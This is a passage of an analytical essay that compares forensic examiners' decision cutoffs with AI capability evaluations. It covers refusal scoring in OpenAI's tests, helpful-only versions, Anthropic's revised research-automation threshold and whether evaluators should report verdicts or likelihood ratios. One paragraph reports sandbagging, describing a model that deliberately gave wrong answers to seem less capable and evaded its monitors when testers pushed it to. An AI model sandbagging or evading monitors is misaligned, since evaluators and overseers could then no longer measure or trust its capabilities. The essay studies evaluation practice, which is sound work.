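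It seems best to keep Luby and Kadane's measurement and drop the conversion into errors. Examiners disagree much more about bullets than about fingerprints, and a court can use that to judge how much a conclusion depends on who gave it. But the court can't infer from the disagreement which examiners used the wrong cutoff, or whether any did. Biedermann would prefer examiners to abandon the three conclusions and report how strong the evidence is.

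### When a model refuses to answer

AI tests have a similar problem. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous questions, so a test of dangerous knowledge will produce refusals as well as right and wrong answers, and the tester has to decide how to score the refusals.

This choice determined one of Astra's results. On OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the published percentages imply that Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right and 6 wrong, and refused or didn't fully answer the other 16. The cutoff is 80%, or 48 questions. Its score could be any of the following:

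- 38/60 = 63.3%, if refusals count as failures
- 38/44 = 86.4%, if the tester leaves them out
- 54/60 = 90%, if refusals count as successes

The last of these is a refusal-adjusted score, which is the one OpenAI uses to decide whether a model has exceeded a cutoff. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves refusals out. The same choice affects OpenAI's other three tests for the High level in biology much less:

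| Test | Cutoff | Refusals as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | about 60% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA (open-ended) | 54% | 41.4% | about 43% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | about 57% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeds two of the four cutoffs if refusals count as failures, and three under either of the other rules. A developer could therefore get the lower count by counting refusals as failures, without changing a cutoff or asking the model new questions.

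Counting the unanswered questions as successes makes a forensic examiner look more reliable, so critics suspect examiners of hiding mistakes. For a developer, it is the cautious choice because it makes a model look more dangerous. OpenAI describes the adjusted score as a conservative upper bound, which is correct as long as the company identifies refusals properly. The raw score is a lower bound, at least on what Astra would get if it answered everything. Luby and Kadane describe American guidance on medical tests that takes much the same approach, with a low and a high error rate instead of a single figure.

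The upper bound becomes less informative as a model refuses more. A model that refused all 60 questions would have an adjusted score of 100% regardless of its knowledge, much as an examiner who always answered "inconclusive" would have no errors. OpenAI says that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes very large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training, not to greater ability. Someone who looked only at the adjusted scores could mistake an increase in refusals for an increase in knowledge.

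Leaving refusals out avoids this, but it assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. Those questions might be easier or harder than the rest, since models don't refuse at random. Having fewer questions also makes the result less certain. A model with a true success rate of exactly 80% would get at least 38 of 44 right about 20% of the time. SecureBio reports that Astra scored 57.8% on its virology test, but a reader can't properly compare this with either of the virology scores that OpenAI published, because SecureBio left refusals out and tested a pre-release version of the model.

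The disagreement over the tacit-knowledge test depends on whether Astra could have correctly answered at least ten of the 16 questions it refused, which is how many more it needed to reach the cutoff. Each question has four options, so guessing would have produced about four correct answers, for a total score of 70%. If Astra had done as well on the refused questions as on the rest, it would have got about 14 right. Unless the refused questions were much harder, OpenAI was therefore probably right to count this result as above the cutoff, though 90% is likely too high.

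### Testing a version that doesn't refuse

When a model refuses questions, its developer can train a helpful-only version, ask it the same questions and count how many it gets right, instead of relying on an estimate. Researchers could similarly forbid fingerprint examiners to answer "inconclusive", but an examiner with a badly smudged print would then have to guess, whereas a model that refuses may be able to answer correctly.

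OpenAI did this for three of its four current tests for the Critical level in biology, but for the High tests, the text of its system card gives refusal-adjusted scores instead. SecureBio also had a helpful-only version but took its virology score from the ordinary one. If OpenAI ran the 60 tacit-knowledge questions on a helpful-only version and published the result, the choice between 63%, 86% and 90% would hardly matter.

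A helpful-only version has had different training, so it is not quite the ordinary model with its refusals switched off. On the Critical tests, OpenAI's version did slightly better than the ordinary Astra at predicting how coronaviruses enter cells (0.45 against 0.42), but worse at predicting the effects of mutations in a human protein (0.35 against 0.40). Differences in either direction are a reason to report both results, as OpenAI did, but they seem a much smaller problem than having to guess how a model would have done in the 16 cases it refused.

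A model might also deliberately give wrong answers to seem less capable, which researchers call sandbagging, and no scoring rule can correct for this. OpenAI found that Astra could do it without its monitors noticing when testers pushed it to evade them. Testers can see a refusal, so they can count it, leave it out or ask a different version of the model, but a deliberate wrong answer looks like ignorance and would lower the score under all three rules.

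Forensic science also differs from AI evaluation in a way that is less favourable to AI developers. In a black-box study, researchers compare examiners' verdicts with the truth about who left a print or which gun fired a bullet. OpenAI's test compares Astra's answers with an answer key, and the verdict comes later, when someone compares the total with 80%. Nobody can yet measure an error rate for that verdict, because there is no large set of models already sorted into dangerous and harmless. Forensic scientists disagree about whether examiners' error rate on bullets is 0.7%, 2% or 66%, but they can calculate it from verdicts on bullets whose source is known.

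## What happens when a threshold moves without anyone saying so?

The error rates in black-box studies were measured on examiners who knew they were being studied. If the same examiners report identifications a little more readily in real cases, those rates no longer apply. American fingerprint examiners don't record a cutoff, so a court could not detect the change, and the examiner might not notice it either.

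### How much does a small shift matter?

Thompson estimated the effect by fitting a signal detection model to the fingerprint study by Ulery and colleagues. In the model, the perceived similarity of prints from different fingers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model best fits the examiners' answers when the curve for prints from the same finger has a mean of 3.52 and a standard deviation of 1.54. In that fit, examiners report an identification above 2.97, an exclusion below 1.21, and an inconclusive result in between.

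At these cutoffs, an identification is about 500 times as probable if the prints come from the same finger as if they don't. Lowering the identification cutoff by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, to 2.75, halves this likelihood ratio to about 250. At a cutoff of 2, the ratio is 39. The examiner then identifies 88% of matching pairs, but the rate of false identifications has risen about fifteenfold, to 2.2%.

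Suppose the other evidence gives a suspect a 1% chance of having left the print. An identification raises this to 83% if the examiner used the original cutoff, but only to 28% if the examiner used a cutoff of 2, and the examiner would write "identification" in the report either way.

Thompson then built a hypothetical legal system in which the verdict depends on a fingerprint examiner and one eyewitness. The eyewitness picks out 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. The court convicts if both identify the suspect. If the eyewitness identifies the suspect and the examiner's answer is inconclusive, it convicts half the time, and otherwise it acquits. Thompson lowered both of the examiner's cutoffs together, in steps of a quarter of a standard deviation. These are some of the results:

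| Cutoffs (identification / exclusion) | Guilty suspects convicted | Innocent suspects convicted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 / 1.75 | 53.2% | 0.61% | 87 |
| 3.00 / 1.25 | 62.4% | 1.61% | 39 |
| 2.50 / 0.75 | 69.6% | 3.48% | 20 |
| 1.75 / 0.00 | 76.4% | 8.10% | 9 |

From the top row to the bottom, the share of guilty suspects convicted rises by less than half, while the share of innocent suspects convicted rises thirteenfold.

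Surprisingly, false identifications cause little of this increase. Under Thompson's rules, the chance of a conviction is

P(eyewitness identifies) × [P(identification) + ½ P(inconclusive)].

At cutoffs of 3.00 and 1.25, inconclusive answers account for about 97% of the wrongful convictions. If only the identification cutoff fell, from 3 to 2, the ratio in the last column would fall only from 39 to about 37. Lowering the exclusion cutoff causes most of the harm because it turns correct exclusions into inconclusives, and this court convicts on half of those when the eyewitness has identified the suspect. In a court that convicted only on an identification, lowering the identification cutoff from 3 to 2 would cut the ratio from about 1,250 to about 100. Which cutoff matters more therefore depends heavily on how courts treat inconclusive answers.

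### Could a lower cutoff be better?

Thompson also scored the verdicts, giving 1 point for a correct one, −1 for acquitting a guilty person and −10 for convicting an innocent one. The highest cutoffs in the table score best if 10% of suspects are guilty, and the lowest score best if 90% are. If half are guilty, the best cutoffs are 3.00 and 1.25, very close to those in the fingerprint study.

This gives some support to Curley and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that knowing about the rest of a case might make examiners more accurate. An examiner could use a lower cutoff when the other evidence against a suspect is strong. But Thompson points out that even when this makes the examiner more accurate, it can make the court less accurate, because the court may count the same evidence twice.

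For example, the eyewitness's identification has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Suppose the examiner hears about it and lowers the identification cutoff to 2. A juror who assumes the usual cutoff would multiply 2.7 by 500 and get a combined ratio of about 1,300, when the correct figure is about 100. Examiners also tend to hear about a case from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted. Thompson thinks examiners who adjust their cutoffs to the case should at least disclose that they did so.

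The study's main weakness is that Thompson chose the sizes of the shifts instead of measuring them. Little is known about where examiners set their cutoffs in real casework, let alone how far those cutoffs move. The model also fits one pair of cutoffs to 169 examiners who probably differed. Thompson offers the conviction rates as illustrations, not as estimates for any real court. The study gives good reason to think small shifts could matter, but it can't show how often they happen.

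### What moves an examiner's cutoff?

An examiner considers two hypotheses, that the prints have the same source and that they have different sources. Information about the case (C) is relevant to the comparison if it changes the probability of what the examiner observes (E) under at least one hypothesis (H), so that P(E | H, C) differs from P(E | H). The fact that a print came from a curved surface is relevant, because the curve may have distorted it. A confession is irrelevant, because it doesn't affect how similar the prints would look if the suspect had left them, or if someone else had.

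Irrelevant information can influence fingerprint examiners. In a small experiment published in 2006, Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had matched in a real case years before. They led the examiners to believe that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three examiners now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one still said they matched. Some might have changed their minds anyway, since Thompson cites a study in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. At that rate, though, four or more of the five would change their conclusions in only about one in 2,000 experiments.

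Examiners also respond to the consequences they expect from a mistake. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has warned that these vary enough between cases and workplaces to greatly affect how willing examiners are to reach a definite conclusion. Laboratory norms also affect conclusions. The FBI, for example, restricts when examiners can eliminate a gun from fine marks alone. Outsiders can at least see a written rule like that, but not an examiner's worry about being blamed for a false identification.

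### Hiding the case, and hiding the test

The simplest remedy is to keep irrelevant information from examiners, for example by having a colleague read the case file and pass on only what the examiner needs. Laboratories can also control the order in which examiners see evidence. Under linear sequential unmasking, which Dror, Thompson and several colleagues proposed in 2015, an examiner records the features of the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's, and must document any later changes. This makes examiners less likely to see features in a smudge just because the suspect's print has them. But the procedure doesn't set how much agreement is enough for an identification, so the cutoff can still move.

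The AAAS recommended slipping samples of known origin into examiners' normal caseload to find out how they behave in ordinary work. The Houston Forensic Science Center has done this since 2015, using mock cases that its quality staff design to look real. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl et al., 2020) reports that the centre submitted 973 blind samples by the end of 2018 and completed 901. Analysts recognized only 51 as tests, so a laboratory can evidently keep such tests secret.

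*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman et al., 2022) reports on 51 mock cases in which examiners reached 570 conclusions, none of which the centre considered unsatisfactory. But when the correct answer was an identification or an elimination, examiners reported an inconclusive about 40% of the time. The results are encouraging about outright mistakes, but they don't show whether examiners use different cutoffs when they know they are in a study. To find out, a laboratory would have to give examiners equally difficult pairs both openly and in secret, then compare the answers.

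### When crossing a line is expensive

A laboratory can keep a fingerprint examiner from learning what result the police want, but the people who assess an AI company's models usually know how a finding would hurt their employer. According to GovAI, Anthropic had an incentive not to find that it had reached a higher capability threshold, because its old policy would then have required very costly safeguards or even a pause.

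In February 2026, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy for Anthropic, described having felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. Karnofsky did not think, however, that the company had made unreasonable decisions.

The earlier formula for the best cutoff shows how this could happen without dishonesty. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should act once the probability of danger exceeds 4.8%. Suppose the developer then decides that crossing the threshold will trigger a pause, which makes a false alarm ten times as bad as before. By the same formula, it should now act only above 33%. In the example where 10% of models are dangerous, the cutoff on the test rises from 0.6 to about 1.75, and the developer catches 60 of 100 dangerous models instead of 92, even though neither the threshold's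 definition nor the test has changed.

Some of this may be reasonable, since an unnecessary pause does harm too. But most of that harm falls on the company, while the public would suffer most of the harm if a dangerous capability were missed. Strict consequences for crossing a threshold can therefore make people safer once a company declares it crossed, but they can also make the company slower to declare it.

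### Four versions of one threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much a line can move in the open. Its wording changed three times in 14 months:

| Version | What counts as crossing | Anthropic's reason for the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Lower level: a model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Upper level: it can dramatically speed up "effective scaling" | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 safeguards (a change made in version 2.1) |
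| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Part of a complete rewrite |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI is probably making progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be | Readers could have taken the old wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI | Keeping progress from slowing down should not count |

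The consequences changed as well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required ASL-3 security at the lower level, along with a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. At the upper level, it required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop even governments from stealing the model. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the lower level and turned the strongest requirements into recommendations for the whole industry.

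The lower level had been getting hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was getting harder and relied more on subjective assessments than the company would like. Under the precautionary rule in version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to treat the model as having crossed the level if it could not rule that out. Anthropic already had ASL-3 security and published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it was doing much of what the lower level required. Removing that level mattered more for future models.

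Anthropic described the April change in two slightly different ways. In its public log, it wrote that the edits did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold. One of these changes replaced a historical baseline with the pace Anthropic would expect without AI's help, which nobody can observe directly.

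The July change made the threshold harder to cross. AI tools that kept the pace of progress steady when it would otherwise have halved would satisfy the comparison in version 3.1 but not the one added in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Version 3.4 also requires that continuing the trend "seems likely to" bring greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could". Anthropic made the change to detect self-reinforcing progress, which is a sensible reason, and it admits that the threshold has been difficult to define.

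The timing still matters because the evidence was so close to the threshold that a minor change in wording or method could determine whether the models counted as having crossed it. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in Anthropic's private risk report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed a threshold of 2.

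On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company had said with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts both expected and observed acceleration. But the company announced the finding in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus, and Zinner found no announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

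### A weaker promise or a more honest one?

Critics of version 3.0 objected mainly to the loss of the commitment to pause. GovAI was also critical at first because it thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments and other companies. Some people also lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the commitment was firmer than it was. An escape clause had already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

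Anthropic argues that if one company paused, less careful developers might take the lead. Karnofsky added that the strongest security standards could not be met in the time available, and that a rule nobody expects to follow distorts planning and risk assessment. GovAI eventually took a more positive view, partly because it had never thought a pause likely. It concluded that being open about these limits was better than retaining a promise the company would not carry out, and it valued the new risk reports.

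Both sides are partly right. The new policy promises less. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and allow itself to weaken them if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them in certain circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, in which case it still commits to delaying development as needed. But a promise protects the public only if the company would keep it, and people disagree about whether Anthropic would have paused.

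The November finding fits either reading. Defenders can say that Anthropic was more willing to declare the threshold met once doing so no longer threatened to stop its work. Critics can reply that Anthropic declared it met only after removing most of the consequences. Anthropic's plan at this threshold includes ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development and having outsiders review its risk reports. These measures are substantial, but they don't include an automatic pause or a firm commitment to security against governments.

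In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Mowshowitz also expects developers to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically falls short. If this is right, the written threshold is a rough guide to what a company will do, and the company's judgement about the evidence matters more.

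### The same words, judged differently

When Anthropic changes the wording of its policy, anyone can compare the old and new versions, ask which models would have crossed each threshold, and criticize the reason for the change. They can do this even when a company calls a substantive change a clarification, as Anthropic partly did in April. A threshold change is much harder to notice when the wording stays the same but the company starts to demand stronger evidence before agreeing that a model has crossed the threshold.

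Thompson's examiners have this problem, and anyone applying a phrase such as "fully automate" could have it too. An assessor might count a model's occasional failures as minor one year and as decisive the next. Karnofsky's belief that Anthropic's decisions were reasonable is some evidence that this did not happen, but people often don't notice when pressure affects their judgement. It could easily have happened in the subjective assessments of Opus 4.6. There is no direct evidence that it did, but outsiders would have trouble finding any.

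A developer could look for such a shift by borrowing from Houston: remove the names and dates from the evidence on older models, mix it with evidence on new ones, and ask assessors to judge all of it by the same definition. If they now passed a model that the company had once considered too close to call, the standard of proof would probably have moved. This method could reveal a change that comparing policy documents would not, though assessors might recognize a model from its scores and there are only a few models to compare.

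## Should an evaluator report a verdict or the strength of the evidence?

One way to keep examiners from shifting their cutoffs is to have them report the strength of the evidence instead of a verdict. A fingerprint examiner could report how strongly two prints support a match and let the court decide whether that is strong enough. Likewise, AI evaluators can either announce that a model has reached a threshold or report the strength of the evidence and let someone else decide whether the model has reached it.

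A categorical examiner says that a mark came from a particular source, while a likelihood-ratio examiner says how many times more probable the observations are if the mark came from that source than if it came from another. Suppose an examiner reports that the marks on two bullets are 1,000 times more probable if the same gun fired both than if different guns did. A juror can accept this and still think that different guns probably fired them, for instance if the suspect's gun is one of 100,000 that the shooter might have used. But a juror who accepts the statement "the same gun fired both bullets" has also accepted the examiner's answer to that question.

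### What examiners may say in court

Most American firearms examiners give verdicts, following a standard from the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE 2011). They may conclude that two marks have a common origin if the marks are in "sufficient agreement". Agreement is sufficient when it exceeds the best anyone has demonstrated between marks from different tools and is consistent with the agreement between marks from the same tool. AFTE considers the chance that another tool made the mark to be then "so remote as to be considered a practical impossibility". It describes the judgement as subjective, though founded on scientific principles and based on training and experience.

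The cutoff set by the best known non-match depends on how many non-matches people have examined. If they have compared n randomly chosen pairs from different guns, the chance that the next such pair agrees better than all of them is 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 pairs, the chance is about one in 1,000, which is small but hardly a practical impossibility. Responding to a Maryland court's ruling in *Abruquah v. State*, AFTE argued that readers should take "likelihood" in its wording to mean "opportunity" and not a statistic. This doesn't help much, since a court still has to know how remote the opportunity is.

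The Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Firearms/Toolmarks Discipline* (2023) bars federal examiners from claiming that a gun's marks are unique, that their methods have a zero error rate, or that they are 100% certain. They may use the phrase "reasonable degree of scientific certainty" only if a judge or the law requires it, and may give a numerical probability only if they have relevant and appropriate data. After a 2023 amendment to the federal rule on expert evidence, the department reviewed all its rules of this kind and concluded that none needed to change, according to its *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports* page.

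These limits remove the worst exaggerations, but an identification is still a statement that two marks came from the same source. The department explains it in two different ways. The first is that the marks provide "extremely strong support" for a common source, which describes a likelihood ratio. The second is that the probability of different sources is "negligible", and that probability also depends on everything else known about the case. Earlier versions called an identification an examiner's "decision". The 2023 version mostly calls it an "opinion", but still describes any conclusion as "ultimately an examiner's decision".

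A national standard could eventually replace this wording. The *Standard Test Method for the Examination and Comparison of Toolmarks* (2025), from OSAC, a body that drafts forensic standards in the United States, was still a proposal in January 2025. It left the scale of conclusions to a separate document, which was also unfinished.

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) recommends likelihood ratios instead. Under its 2015 guideline, examiners consider how probable their findings are under each of two competing propositions, typically the prosecution's and the defence's. They can estimate these probabilities using their own judgement and translate the resulting ratio into a phrase such as "strong support". Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, point out that a phrase, unlike a number, can't be multiplied by prior odds.

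### Who weighs the costs?

The main argument against verdicts comes from decision theory. Biedermann, Bozza and Taroni treat an identification as a decision, and how good that decision is depends on the value of its possible consequences as well as on the evidence. To apply the cost rule given earlier, an examiner needs a base rate and a judgment of how bad each mistake would be.

Suppose a pair of prints has a likelihood ratio of 500. If a false identification is 10 times as bad as a missed one, the examiner needs to be more than 91% sure that the suspect is the source before reporting an identification. With these prints, that requires at least a 2% chance that the suspect was the source before the comparison. If a false identification is 100 times as bad, that prior chance must be at least about 17%.

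A court is better placed than an examiner to supply both inputs. It hears the alibi, the eyewitnesses and the rest of the evidence, much of which a careful laboratory hides from its examiners. It also has the authority to decide how many guilty people should go free to protect an innocent one, which an examiner's experience doesn't confer. Biedermann and colleagues offer the theory as a reference point for people to check their intuitive reasoning against before they act. They don't want examiners or courts to calculate every decision mechanically.

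*Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said* (Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues, 2019) uses decision theory to defend inconclusive results against the complaint that they give a court no useful direction. Reporting an inconclusive result can have the lowest expected loss when the evidence is middling and both possible mistakes are bad enough.

### How strong is an identification?

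An examiner might reply that the base rate and the harm from a wrong verdict don't matter when the evidence is overwhelming, since a likelihood ratio of a billion leads to the same verdict under almost any assumptions about either. DNA evidence can easily be this strong, but other kinds may not be.

Black-box studies make it possible to check. In the study of bullets by the FBI and Ames Laboratory, the share of same-gun comparisons that ended in an identification, divided by the share of different-gun comparisons that did, gives a likelihood ratio of

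(1,076 / 1,405) / (20 / 2,842) = 0.766 / 0.0070 ≈ 109.

Calculating this doesn't require deciding whether inconclusives are errors, because each answer has its own ratio. An elimination, for example, is about 12 times as probable if the guns are different than if they are the same. The figure of 109 is uncertain mainly because it depends on only 20 false identifications. The 95% interval would be about 70 to 170 if these were independent, and wider if a few examiners or difficult pairs produced most of them.

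An identification with a ratio of 109 raises a prior of 1% to 52%, and a prior of 50% to 99%. The probability of different sources would fall below one in 10,000, which is one possible meaning of "negligible", only if the court was already about 99% sure that it was the right gun before the examiner testified. On a scale from the Association of Forensic Science Providers, a ratio between 100 and 1,000 is "moderately strong" support, and "extremely strong" support requires a ratio above a million. The Justice Department doesn't tie its phrase to that scale. If the bullets in the study were harder to compare than those in real cases, the ratio in real cases could be higher, but it would have to be about 10,000 times higher to reach a million.

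This ratio is an average over all identifications, some of which are much better founded than others. In *Not all identification conclusions are equal*, Busey and Coon (2023) estimated a separate ratio for each pair of fingerprints, using only the spread of examiners' answers. They assumed that examiners' impressions of a pair follow a bell curve along a hidden scale of similarity, which cutoffs divide into the three conclusions, and they found the curve that best reproduced the answers for each pair. They then added up the curves for all same-finger pairs and, separately, for all different-finger pairs. To get each pair's ratio, they compared the heights of the two totals at the centre of that pair's curve.

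For one pair of fingerprints, 28 of the 46 examiners using the standard three conclusions reported an identification, 15 an inconclusive result and three an exclusion. The likelihood ratio for that pair was 7.7. For another pair, every examiner reported an identification, and the ratio was over 100,000. If two of the 28 had worked in the same laboratory, the laboratory would have reported both pairs as identifications. Busey and Coon also applied the method to 491 pairs from the study by Ulery and colleagues. Among the pairs that most examiners had called identifications, the ratios ranged from about 50 to 20,000.

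These numbers describe examiners' judgements rather than the prints. Statistical models that work directly from the position of features in a print have produced ratios between 100,000 and 10 billion. Busey and Coon say they would prefer such models if they could replace or improve on human judgement. They suggest that, until then, an examiner could rank each new pair against six reference pairs with known ratios to get a number instead of a verdict.

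### Can scientists leave values out?

Philosophers of science had a version of this argument in the 1950s. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. Someone must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, he argued that we should demand much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

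Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses and let other people act on them, rather than accept or reject the hypotheses themselves. One of his reasons was that a single hypothesis can guide many different decisions. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus might be good enough for treating animals but not for treating children, so a scientist who simply accepts the hypothesis has chosen a cutoff that can't suit every use. The case for likelihood ratios in court is similar, except that Jeffrey's scientist reports the probability of the hypothesis, while an examiner who reports a likelihood ratio leaves that probability to the jury.

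Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, which still requires a value judgement. Jeffrey thought that having a degree of belief was different from accepting a claim about it. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether a scientist needs value judgements to choose a method, stop collecting data and report a number.

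In 2000, Heather Douglas examined the choices scientists make before they reach a conclusion, using studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists had looked at the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Calling a borderline slide cancerous risks unnecessary regulation, while calling it healthy risks leaving people exposed to a poison. Even a scientist who reports only the final probability has already made hundreds of these judgments. Douglas concluded that scientists should consider the consequences of error when they choose methods and describe data, as well as when they accept a conclusion.

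Forensic examiners do the same when they decide whether a faint line in a smudge is a ridge. In AI evaluations, the clearest example is OpenAI's treatment of refusals, where it would rather overstate the danger than understate it. This value judgement is sensible, but OpenAI makes it before anyone compares the score with a cutoff.

Jeffrey's proposal is still useful even if Douglas is right that evaluators can't keep values out of their numbers, because some value judgements are easier to undo than others. A reader who dislikes OpenAI's treatment of refusals can recalculate the score if the company reports how many there were, but can't do so from a rating of "High" alone.

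### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made the best-known attack on likelihood ratios, though they don't defend verdicts. They object that advocates present likelihood ratios as the only logical way to testify, when the underlying theory doesn't support this. Under Bayes' rule, jurors should update their prior odds with their own likelihood ratio, but in court the expert's ratio replaces it.

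Lund and Iyer argue that nothing in Bayesian decision theory justifies this substitution, because the theory is about how one person should reason, and the ratio depends on personal assumptions. For example, to calculate the probability of the evidence if the suspect is innocent, someone has to decide who else might have left it and how likely each of them is to have done so. An expert who considers a random stranger and a juror who suspects the defendant's brother could get very different ratios from the same DNA profile.

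People considering the same suspects can still choose different statistical models. Lund and Iyer give an example in which investigators compare the refractive index of ten fragments from a broken window with that of five fragments found on a suspect. The likelihood ratio depends on how much the index varies within one window and between windows. Data were available on 49 fragments from a single pane and 2,269 samples from different panes. Textbook treatments assume that the variation within a pane follows a normal distribution. Lund and Iyer tried many other distributions that also fitted the data and found that the choice substantially changed the ratio.

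The problem is worst where the evidence looks strongest. In a second example, they simulated 10,000 fingers and had a computer score the similarity of pairs of prints. Among 100,000 pairs from different fingers, the highest score was 36, so the data alone can't determine the denominator of the ratio for a score of 37. By the rule of three, the true chance that different fingers score above 36 could be anywhere from zero to about three in 100,000, and the value used depends on the curve the analyst chooses.

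Checking a large ratio takes many trials. As with propensity tests, confirming an error rate below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without an error, but the fingerprint study had only 4,083 comparisons of prints from different sources.

Lund and Iyer suggest that experts list the sets of assumptions they consider reasonable, from the loosest to the strictest, and show the range of ratios that each set allows. They call the result an uncertainty pyramid. In some cases, such as when a sample contains plenty of DNA from one or two people, they expect the range to be narrow enough for most people to accept a single number.

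*A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”* (2018) defends likelihood ratios and attributes the criticism to a lack of understanding of the approach. It also states that all parties already agree that a court should not accept an expert's ratio without further consideration. That narrows the disagreement considerably. But to consider a ratio further, courts need to know how it would change under other reasonable assumptions, and a single ratio doesn't include that information.

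Busey and Coon's results illustrate the problem, although they conclude that their ratios are "relatively insensitive" to their assumptions. When they replaced the bell curves with curves that have heavier tails, no ratio in either set of prints exceeded 1,100, and the ratio for the clearest pair fell more than a hundredfold. A figure of "100,000" given to a juror would therefore depend as much on the choice of curve as on the prints. The ordering of the pairs may still be reliable, and so may the finding that many identifications are weaker than they sound.

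None of this makes verdicts better, because an examiner who reports an identification has made similar assumptions without writing them down. In a NIST summary, Lund said, "Just because we have a tool, we should not assume it's good enough." Lund and Iyer later joined Swofford and colleagues in recommending full tables of results. Anyone can use these tables to work out a likelihood ratio, as in the bullet example, and see how many errors it is based on.

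### What do jurors make of it?

Jurors can also easily misread likelihood ratios, taking "1,000 times more probable if the suspect is the source" to mean that there is only one chance in 1,000 that the suspect isn't. Busey and Coon cite experiments in which people tended instead to give ratios less weight than the numbers justified. Verdicts can be misread too. According to research Busey and Coon cite, laypeople usually take "identification" to exclude everyone else in the world, although examiners learn not to testify to that.

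Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, tested how mock jurors respond when experts qualify their testimony with error rates and likelihood ratios. In an online survey, 897 people read testimony about either fingerprints or a new technique for comparing voices, along with a judge's instructions, and then voted. The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times as high for fingerprints as for voices.

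Jurors evidently bring their own ideas about which sciences to trust. If they give a ratio of 100 less weight when it comes from a voice expert than from a fingerprint examiner, they are misusing the number as textbooks define it. But by Lund and Iyer's reasoning they may be justified, because they have less reason to think the expert's ratio is correct when the technique is unfamiliar. The study used written testimony and its jurors did not deliberate, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a real trial.

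Unlike jurors, most people who read AI evaluations, such as a company's executives or a regulator's staff, can ask questions, request the data and learn what an interval means. The difficulty of explaining a likelihood ratio to them is therefore a weak reason to report a verdict instead.

### "Reaches Critical", or the evidence for it

In the summary of Astra's system card, OpenAI gives a verdict: the model "reaches" Critical in cybersecurity. A report on the strength of the evidence might instead read like this:

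Astra solved 38% of Irregular's realistic hacking challenges (95% interval: 32% to 44%), but none of the seven hardest. It broke into a widely used browser and operating system without expert guidance. OpenAI's evaluators estimated an 80% probability that Astra meets the definition of Critical, and a 2% probability that someone uses it to cause severe harm within a year with the planned safeguards in place.

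The last two figures are invented, since OpenAI has published nothing like them. With real figures, readers could apply their own cutoffs. A hospital that can easily bring forward its software updates might do so at a 10% chance that Astra is Critical. A government considering blocking the release would probably require a higher chance. As Jeffrey pointed out about vaccines, a single verdict can't serve readers who need different cutoffs.

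A verdict loses the most information when the estimate is near the threshold. METR's best estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic was almost exactly at the threshold, so "crossed" and "not crossed" were about equally defensible. Readers learned more from the estimate and the range than they would have from either verdict.

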